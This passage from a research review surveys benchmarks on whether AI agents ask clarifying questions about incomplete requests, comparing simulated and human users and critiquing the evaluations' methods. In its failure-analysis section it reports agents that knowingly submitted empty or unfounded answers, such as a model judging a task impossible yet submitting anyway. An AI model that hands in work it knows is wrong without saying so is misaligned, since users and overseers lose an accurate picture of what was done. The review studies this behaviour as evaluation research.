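Some tests have a language model grade the conversation as well as the outcome. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measured both and found that agents can rank very differently on the two. Each of its 2,620 problems opens with a deliberately vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is coming up. The simulated user knows that this means a Lakers basketball game in October and reveals the details as the agent asks. Two follow-up requests come next, and one model judges whether the agent fulfilled each of the three.

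The same model grades the whole dialogue on five aspects: correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. Four of the nine agents show how far the results diverge:

| Agent | Requests fulfilled | Dialogue quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% (1st of nine) | 0.809 (2nd) |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% (2nd) | 0.685 (7th) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% (7th) | 0.646 (9th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% (8th) | 0.817 (1st) |

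Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any agent, and its concise dialogues scored high on efficiency whether or not the user got an answer.

With only nine agents, one outlier can change a correlation considerably. Leaving out GPT-5.4-mini raises it from 0.23 to about 0.64, so the two measures are more closely related than the lower figure suggests. The weighting also matters, because adaptability, the aspect that covers clarification, makes up only a tenth of the quality score. Ranking the nine agents on adaptability alone gives a correlation with task success of about 0.58. A developer who wants to know whether an agent handles vague requests well would learn more from its adaptability score than from its overall quality score.

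The judge's verdicts on task success agreed fairly well with human verdicts (0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and its quality grades agreed less well (0.53). Neither the verdicts nor the grades measure how many of the withheld details an agent asked for, so ToolTurns cannot distinguish an agent that failed to ask from one that asked and then used the wrong tool.

### Replacing the simulated user with people

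*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the simulated users. The researchers ran all 115 retail tasks from τ-bench with different models playing the customer, keeping GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may communicate more clearly, or its training data may have included the tasks.

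Then they had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose these tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. There were nine groups of participants, one with 22 people and the rest with about 40 each. Six groups were American: white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant read a customer's instructions and chatted with the agent to complete four tasks.

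The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, close to its average of 50% with simulated customers, which was set by design. But at some difficulty levels the two rates were far apart, in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues average these gaps across the difficulty levels, ignoring direction, to get a calibration error, which was 15.1 points for the Americans.

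Part of that error probably comes from how they chose the tasks. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a task fails, and some tasks failed all five by chance. Those tasks would succeed more often if rerun with any customer, including the same simulated one. The comparison used the original five runs as the simulated result, so it counts this improvement as a difference between people and simulations. New simulated runs would have separated the improvement from any real difference.

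The differences between groups of people do not have this problem, because everyone drew from the same tasks:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

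The gap between the two American dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the lower figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases about twice as often. The agent asked questions slightly more often when talking to people (56.3% of its messages) than to simulated customers (51.8%).

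Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault in each. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes with tools, and might overlook misunderstandings that the agent could have cleared up by asking a question. However, some of the human errors came from the experiment itself, such as skipping a line of the instructions, which real customers don't have.

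Changing the simulated customer's instructions gave mixed results. When the researchers told it to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans, but rose for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan equivalent increased it by 8.6.

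A larger experiment suggests that simulated users are easier to serve partly because they volunteer more information. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to ask for the other details.

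More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than with human users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the four models not following the task instructions. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic. People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

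### Conclusions that hold up with an unrealistic user

In tests like HiL-Bench, agents fail without a detail and succeed once they have it. This result does not depend on simulated users, because nobody answers questions in the run with the detail or the run without it. Question recall is also fairly reliable if the simulated user can only answer from a list, since that user cannot volunteer anything and the agent has to notice the gap and ask.

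Rankings of agents based on simulated users are moderately reliable. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests emotional support and not tool use, two simulated users produced very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.93) once the researchers removed each simulator's scores for its own model, which it had favoured. Agreement with a human ranking was lower, at 0.82 for one simulator and 0.70 for the other. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for simulated users who kept their original goals but were as difficult as possible, for example by revealing information late. On the retail tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's single-attempt success fell from 58.8% to 38.4%, and Kimi K2.6's from 55.2% to 27.2%. Yet the three agents tested finished in the same order with difficult users as with ordinary ones on each of the three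 sets of tasks.

That experiment also shows that absolute success rates from simulations are unreliable. The chance that Kimi K2.6 would complete a retail task four times out of four fell from 32% to zero. Simulations are equally weak evidence of how well an agent will serve a particular group of people, or how many questions real users will tolerate. They may also overstate how well agents do after asking a question, because simulated users tend to give clear and complete answers. In Ask2Decide, the test built on optimisation problems, real people were more likely than simulated users to leave out the fact that would have corrected the agent.

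Checking that a simulated user is realistic does not guarantee that its results can be trusted. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or stating every requirement at the start. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six. All three missed a user instructed to favour one agent, the fault most likely to corrupt a ranking of agents. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, although they designed those checks with such faults in mind. When they applied the checks to six simulated users, the one that behaved most like real users did not produce the ranking closest to that from real users.

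Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with human users to see whether the ranking stays the same.

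## Whether agents notice gaps while working

Some gaps are visible in the request itself. If a user asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric, an agent can object before it opens the database. Other requests, like the shirt return, look complete until the agent starts looking up details. If a user asks for a list of overcrowded schools, the agent needs to ask what "overcrowded" means only if neither the database nor the accompanying notes define it. A request to filter schools by overall rating seems clear until the agent finds seven rating columns with similar labels.

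The database examples come from HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in spring 2026. To measure how much an agent's ability to notice gaps depends on seeing the data, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks in a setting where it could ask questions but not see the databases or notes. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to both sources. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work will therefore miss most gaps in tasks like these, unless it asks about every term that might turn out to be undefined.

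### Results on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 in SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks. According to the test's leaderboard page, the instructions told each model that a knowledgeable person was available and that it should ask about anything it couldn't work out from its environment, so the models didn't have to infer that questions were welcome. The table reports pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

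| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
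| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

An agent can notice most gaps and still fail most tasks, because it has to close every gap in a task to pass. Claude found 61% of the database gaps, and a database task has four on average. If its chance of finding each gap were independent, Claude would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Its actual pass rate was 39%.

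The GPT models had little chance of passing because they asked so few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 question per database task and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.7, and each question can close only one gap. Codex's pass rates of 5.3% and 2.0% are close to the 5% that the test's designers accepted for agents that had nobody to ask, so it gained little or nothing from being able to ask questions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap.

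No model found more than 37% of the software gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming has conventions for almost everything, so a model fills a gap with common practice without noticing it. No such convention exists for how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. This explanation fits the results for Claude and Gemini, which did much worse on software than on databases, but both GPT models found slightly more gaps in software.

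### How the runs failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort more than 3,600 failures into types. The broad categories were misuse of tools, faulty logic, and "alignment", which here means pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information.

On database tasks with nobody to ask, 76–89% of the GPT models' logic failures came from working confidently from wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, it wrote in its notes that the live database had no "economic_resilience" column, but still used that column to represent "stable economic conditions". Being able to ask questions changed these patterns very little, since a model that has not noticed a gap has no reason to ask about it.

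Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In one kind of case, it reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. This failure is particularly wasteful because the model had already worked out what the user needed to know. Trinh and colleagues read the runs and found no other model that stated outright that a database task was impossible, and no model that did so on software tasks.

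The highlighted figure for this pattern, 45% of Claude's alignment failures, is weaker evidence. It represents nine of 20 failures in runs where Claude had no tool for asking questions. When Claude could ask, the count was eight of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. Those samples are too small to show that Claude does this more than the others. The pattern also accounted for only a small share of Claude's failures, since 97 of those in the runs without a question tool were logic errors.

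Gemini's failures changed the most when it could ask questions. Without that option, 56% of its tool failures on database tasks were runs where it explored but never took the critical step. With it, 82% were runs where it acted wrongly. Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking led Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. However, both kinds of failure fell in number, stalled runs from 28 to three and wrong actions from 19 to 14.

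All these categories depend on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4. Its agreement score of 0.93 compares its own verdicts across two runs, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. Trinh and colleagues also checked random samples by hand and adjusted the definitions until they found no systematic disagreement.

### Commercial harnesses and newer models

SWE-agent is a research harness, and most programmers use commercial ones. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) reran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses in May 2026. With the default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. Both harnesses have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which is when many of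 the gaps appear.

The researchers then added detailed instructions about when to ask, along with a second question tool. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to warnings that it would fail if it did not ask, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. Claude Code responded more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but it would produce many needless questions on ordinary projects, where the code often does.

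Newer models do far better. The Trinh and colleagues leaderboard stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Model, run in SWE-agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium effort) | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium effort) | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |

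The list's metric is unlabelled, but the scores are consistent with pass@3 over all 300 tasks. The scores can be compared with each other but not with the earlier results, since the paper reports a combined pass rate of only 24% for Opus 4.6. The leaders' margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Better programming explains part of the rise. HiL-Bench's software tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* show the best agents solving about 99% of a later version of that test. But however well an agent programs, it cannot fill a gap when only the user knows the answer, so the top agents must also be finding many more gaps. By the same rough arithmetic, an agent needs to find about four gaps in five on each attempt to score 80.

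The improvement may be partly specific to this kind of test, because 200 of the tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues had already shown that training on such tasks raises scores on similar ones. Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, below Opus 4.7's 41.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below GPT-5.5, although the margins of error overlap in both cases.

### Ambiguous web searches

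A programming agent may find that a column or a value is missing, but on the web a vague description often leads to a famous match, with nothing on the page to show that the user meant something else. *INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions designed to test this problem. Annotators wrote each question by pairing an obscure target with a similar but better-known alternative and using only features the two share.

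One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The correct answer is Hornussen, in which players use a long rod to hit a puck across a fan-shaped field, though baseball is a tempting answer. The simulated user has the details about the puck, rod and field, but can answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

Of the 17 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 did best, with 13.7% of its answers correct. It scored 9.5% when it could search but not ask, so being able to ask added only about four points. When the researchers gave it the hidden facts, it scored 67.9%. Most models asked few questions, even though their instructions warned that their first understanding was probably incomplete. When the limit was raised from five steps to 20 on a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 still asked only 1.9 questions per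 task, up from 1.1.

Deng and colleagues then forced the models to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight. Claude Sonnet 4 improved modestly, and GPT-4o-mini got worse. Without being forced, GPT-4o-mini already asked a question in 74% of its steps, but its questions did not help and it got only 7% of answers right. Asking too few questions was therefore a large part of GPT-5's problem but a small part of GPT-4o-mini's.

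Even when forced to ask questions, GPT-5 scored well below the 67.9% reached when every hidden fact was supplied. A yes-or-no answer conveys little, and an agent can only ask about possibilities it has already thought of, such as whether the players hit a puck. The 67.9% score therefore overstates what the agent could have achieved by asking.

Deng and colleagues also report that scores hardly changed across models released over 15 months, while scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult search questions with no missing information, rose sevenfold. However, they revised any question that at least two of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer by searching alone. This probably flattened the trend in their scores, because it removed questions that the newest models found easy.

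Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer models in June 2026 on longer searches, in which each finding leads to the next. Their test, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguous points in each. The 463 ambiguities are of four types:

- several people, works or other things fit the description (38%);
- the request contains a factual error (27%);
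- the answer depends on a date or version (24%);
- the request does not say which standard to judge or rank by (11%).

If the agent asked a suitable question, a simulated user gave it a prepared clue. Agents could choose whether to ask. Each model ran once with no hint that the task might be ambiguous and once with a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. The detection score in the table combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1.

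| Model | Tasks solved, no reminder | Tasks solved, reminder | Detection score, no reminder | Detection score, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 51.8% |
| Average of ten models | 28.6% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 64.9% |

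The reminder raised detection by about 20 points on average but tasks solved by only five points. One likely reason is that agents in DiscoBench often guess correctly, and asking doesn't help in those cases. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* reports that agents got past 56.5% of ambiguous points when they guessed straight away, 93.4% when they searched and then asked, and only 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed.

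Tao and colleagues take the repeated searching as a sign that the model had spotted the ambiguity but never asked about it. That is plausible, but agents probably also search longest on the hardest points, which would lower their success whatever they did next. When the researchers removed the ambiguity from the questions, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 points, depending on the model. This comparison is more informative because it does not depend on the agents' own choices.

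The models detected factual errors most easily, because the search results contradicted them. They did worse when several things fitted the description or the standard was unclear, because everything they found was consistent with a wrong reading. Noticing a gap and wording a good question were also separate skills. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 in the whole test, but nearly 90% of them led to progress.

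### Whether tests that rule out guessing exaggerate the problem

HiL-Bench and InteractComp both exclude tasks that agents can usually pass without asking. Real requests are full of gaps that an agent can fill with a sensible default, and many wrong guesses do little harm. HiL-Bench also fails an agent that misses even one of several gaps. A pass rate of 9% therefore doesn't mean an agent would mishandle 91% of the incomplete requests it receives at work.

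But without the exclusion, lucky guesses would count as successes. MediQ is a test in which a model questions a patient before answering a medical question. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that a fairly small model got 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the incomplete information alone.

The objection also has less force against the share of gaps found than against pass rates, because that share does not shrink as a task gains more gaps. HiL-Bench keeps only gaps where a guess will almost certainly fail, so an agent that saved its questions for when they mattered most should do better there than on ordinary work. The early-2026 models found between 14% and 61% of these gaps, which is hard to explain as a sensible reluctance to interrupt. Ambiguity also greatly reduces performance on DiscoBench, even though guessing often works there.

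Newer models also rarely ask questions when the omissions are less contrived. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, and in some of its requests the user leaves requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Across the whole test, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

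Some of that silence may have been reasonable, since an agent doesn't need to ask about every unstated requirement. Astra's score of 65 on HiL-Bench is probably a poor guide to how often it will ask when a user's request seems complete but isn't, because on that benchmark it is instructed to ask when stuck and every gap blocks the task.

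## How often agents ask and what the answers are worth

LHAW, the set of 285 altered tasks that Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, differs from HiL-Bench in including tasks where an agent can simply get on with the work. Its tasks come from three older tests. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and call the right tools among many connected services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. Pu and colleagues' trial runs divided them as follows:

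| Kind of task | Agents always failed without the detail (critical) | Results varied | Agents could infer the detail (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Office work | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Software | 31 | 34 | 35 |

Pu and colleagues tested five models from the second half of 2025. They ran each model on every task three times with nobody to ask and three times with a simulated user. In the runs with a user, they warned the model that the task "may be missing critical information" and told it to ask for missing details. The ask rates below are therefore probably higher than in ordinary use, where models get no such warning.

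### Results with and without a user

The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts. The software comparison did not include Claude Opus 4.5.

| Tasks | Model | Complete request | Detail missing, nobody to ask | Detail missing, user available | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
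| Tool use | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Tool use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Software | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Software | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Software | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Software | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The ask rates for tool use may be slightly too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 280 of 300 runs, or 93%, and their count for Gemini 3 Flash works out at 44%. The models rank in the same order on both sets of figures.

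How far scores drop when a detail is missing depends mostly on the mix of tasks the researchers chose, so the recovery is more informative. On tool use, Opus 4.5 regained 31 of the 53 points it had lost, and Gemini 3 Flash regained 21 of 49. Almost all of the recovery came from the 50 tasks with critical gaps, where Opus 4.5 went from 14% to 70% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 76%.

With a user available, four of the five models completed a larger share of tool-use tasks when two details had been removed than when one had. Opus 4.5 completed 81% of the tasks with two details removed and 74% of those with one. This may be because a request missing two details is more obviously incomplete. But the two groups contained different tasks, 62 with two details removed and 38 with one, so the difference could also be due to chance.

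On office tasks, having a user to ask helped much less. Success rose by four to seven points for every model, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 18%. Even on the original tasks, where nothing was missing, the models completed only 54–69%, so an answer from the user often removed just one of several obstacles.

### Silence on software tasks

Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 79% of its office runs and 11% of its software runs, though the warning was the same in both. Asking so rarely hurt its software results. In the critical group, it completed 96% of software tasks when the request was missing nothing, 45% when a detail was missing, and 48% when a detail was missing but a user was available.

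GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on software may overstate how much the answers helped. With nobody to ask, it completed none of the 31 critical tasks and all 69 of the others. No other model's results split this cleanly. This would happen if Pu and colleagues had sorted the software tasks by GPT-5.2's own runs and then reused those runs as its score. Some of the 31 would then be tasks it failed by bad luck and might have completed on another try, even without a user.

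How often a model asks varies between experiments. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reused office tasks from *LHAW* and gave three of the same models the same warning, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions (87% in *LHAW*), Sonnet 4.5 in 23% (79%) and Gemini 3 Flash in none (32%). The models ranked in the same order, but the rates were much lower, perhaps because the sessions covered only seven of the underlying tasks. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will interrupt people has to measure it on the work the agent will do.

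### Why extra questions added little

According to the published counts, GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions over the tool-use runs and Opus 4.5 asked about 210. Their gains were nearly equal, at 32 and 31 points, so Opus 4.5 gained about twice as much per question (0.15 points against 0.07). On software, where the other models hardly asked, GPT-5.2 had by far the largest total gain.

The extra questions helped little because many of them were about missing details that did not matter. GPT-5.2 asked a question in at least 40 of its 60 runs on benign tool-use tasks, even though agents could work out the missing detail themselves. Its success rate on those tasks fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of two tasks. Of its 32 points, 31 came from the critical tasks.

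In another experiment, on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 74% of runs with a critical gap and 58% of runs with a benign one, so it only weakly distinguished the two. When the researchers told it to write a plan before acting, its ask rate rose to 88% on benign gaps but only to 77% on critical ones. Planning made the agent notice more missing information but did not help it judge which gaps mattered, and overall success did not improve.

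Gain per question has its own bias, which favours agents that rarely ask. The highest figure for any model and kind of task was 0.24, for Gemini 3 Pro on office work. That figure is based on about four extra completed tasks, and the model left most of the critical gaps unresolved. A model that asked one excellent question and guessed everywhere else would score even higher.

The definition of a needless question is also debatable. In Pu and colleagues' published code, the right decision is to ask when the gap is critical and to proceed otherwise, even on tasks where agents succeed in only one or two runs out of three. This rule is sensible if a failure only means running the task again, but for an agent that sends payments, a one-in-three chance of failure would easily justify a question.

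### A waiting user and a busy one

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when interrupting the user is more disruptive. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks with one of three descriptions of the user added to its instructions. The user was either waiting in a live session to answer, doing other work but available, or very busy with high-stakes tasks. Without a user, the agent earned 39.3% of the available partial credit.

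| Description of the user | Questions asked | Partial credit | Gain per question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to help | 266 | 64.9% | 0.09 |
| Working, but available | 241 | 63.1% | 0.10 |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% | 0.13 |
| Very busy | 124 | 56.0% | 0.13 |

The agent adjusted in the right direction and cut questions selectively. It asked 0.99 questions per run on critical gaps when the user was waiting, and 0.22 on benign gaps when the user was busy. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is good at identifying which questions are optional.

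Sonnet 4.5 was still far from perfect at judging when to ask. The instructions for the busy user allowed it to interrupt whenever going ahead would lead to a factual failure, so an agent that could identify those cases would have dropped only unnecessary questions and lost no points. Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.6 points lower than in the run with no description, so some of the questions it dropped were necessary. With the waiting user, it asked 80 additional questions but gained only 2.3 points.

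The descriptions also contained instructions. The one for the waiting user ended with "Do not guess", and the one for the busy user told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The model may have followed these instructions without weighing the user's time. To rule this out, the researchers would have to describe only the user's circumstances, for example that they were in a meeting, and let the agent decide whether to ask. They also tested only one model, so it is unclear whether a model that asks often, such as GPT-5.2, would adjust as much.

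### Faults in the questions

Even when agents asked, they often asked badly. Pu and colleagues had a language model check the tool-use runs that included a question for seven kinds of fault:

| Fault | Lowest share of runs | Highest share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly worded question, usually several questions in one | 45% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 97% (GPT-5.2) |
| Question about the wrong thing | 35% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 47% (GPT-5.2) |
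| Too few questions for what was missing | 21% (GPT-5.2) | 31% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Repeated or unnecessary questions | 8% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 38% (GPT-5.2) |
| Misreading the answer | 8% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (GPT-5.2) |
| Not using a correct answer properly | 7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 15% (GPT-5.2) |
| Asking at the wrong time | 0% (both Gemini models) | 4% (GPT-5.2) |

The most common fault, asking several questions in one message, may be the least serious. The questions are harder to answer fully that way, but they interrupt the user only once, which a busy person might prefer to a series of separate messages. The simulated user on these tasks had instructions to answer whatever parts it could.

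Questions about the wrong thing are a bigger problem, because the user spends time answering and the agent still lacks the information it needs. Agents asked such questions in 41% of all the runs with a question and 58% of those that failed. They asked too few questions in 26% and 48%, respectively. Pu and colleagues write in their summary of the work that this pattern suggests poor questions are a key obstacle to recovering the lost performance. The evidence is partly circular, though, because one of the labels for too few questions applied only if the agent had recovered less than half of the missing information, and an agent without that information would usually fail.

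Some runs failed even after the agent asked a good question. Gemini 3 Flash did not properly use a correct answer in 12% of the runs where it asked a question. Among the runs of this kind that failed, the share was 41%, though there were only 32 of them.

### Software issues cut down to a summary

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in February 2025, a year before LHAW. It separated the ability to notice an incomplete request from the ability to use an answer. The final version, published in 2026 under the name Ambig-SWE, used newer models. Most of the models are now outdated, but the design is still useful.

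The researchers took 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had checked for completeness. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each one that conveyed the general problem and left out the details needed to solve it. Agents then worked under three conditions:

- the full report, with nobody to ask;
- the summary, with nobody to ask;
- the summary, with a simulated user who had the full report and whom the agent had to question.

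The third condition required agents to ask questions because they otherwise hardly ever did. It therefore measures what agents can do with answers, not whether they would have asked for them.

All six models solved more issues with answers than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, both from 2024, reached about 80% of the success rate they had with the full report. Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, reached 89%, but it had up to 100 steps per task, while the 2024 models had 30.

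These percentages may somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. The full report did not necessarily contain that information, and a real user might not have it. Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations in only 9% of its runs, but solved 60% of those issues, compared with 38% of the rest. Deepseek-v2 obtained them in 31% of its runs, and in the rest it did worse than it had with the summary and no user.

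In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional and gave each agent either a full report or a summary. They also varied how strongly they encouraged questions. In a neutral instruction, they told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, they told agents that success depended on having all the details. A good agent would ask about every summary but not about any full report.

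| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral | Asked about full reports, neutral | Asked about summaries, strong | Asked about full reports, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

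When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly every report, so it became no better at telling incomplete reports from complete ones. Sonnet 3.5 found far more of the incomplete reports but also began to question complete ones. Only Sonnet 4 both found more incomplete reports and questioned fewer complete ones. Deepseek-v2 asked less when the researchers encouraged it more, and they could not explain why.

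Qwen 3 Coder, from 2025, never asked a question when asking was optional. When it had to ask, it averaged six questions per task, more than any other model, and solved significantly more issues as a result. So it could write useful questions and use the answers. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information with four questions, because it tended to read the code first and ask only about what it could not find there.

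Sonnet 4's results probably overstate how well it would notice an ordinary omission. The summaries averaged about 18% of the length of the full reports in words, so an agent could often recognise an incomplete report by its length. In LHAW, the request lacks one or two details but otherwise looks normal. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they missed any questions about gaps that an agent discovered later in the code.

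*CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents still miss necessary questions when the model is left to decide whether to ask. In October 2026, it tested programming agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared direct prompting, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues had used, with a procedure that first collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, the procedure better balanced finding necessary questions with avoiding needless ones for all four models.

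## Choosing the right questions over several turns

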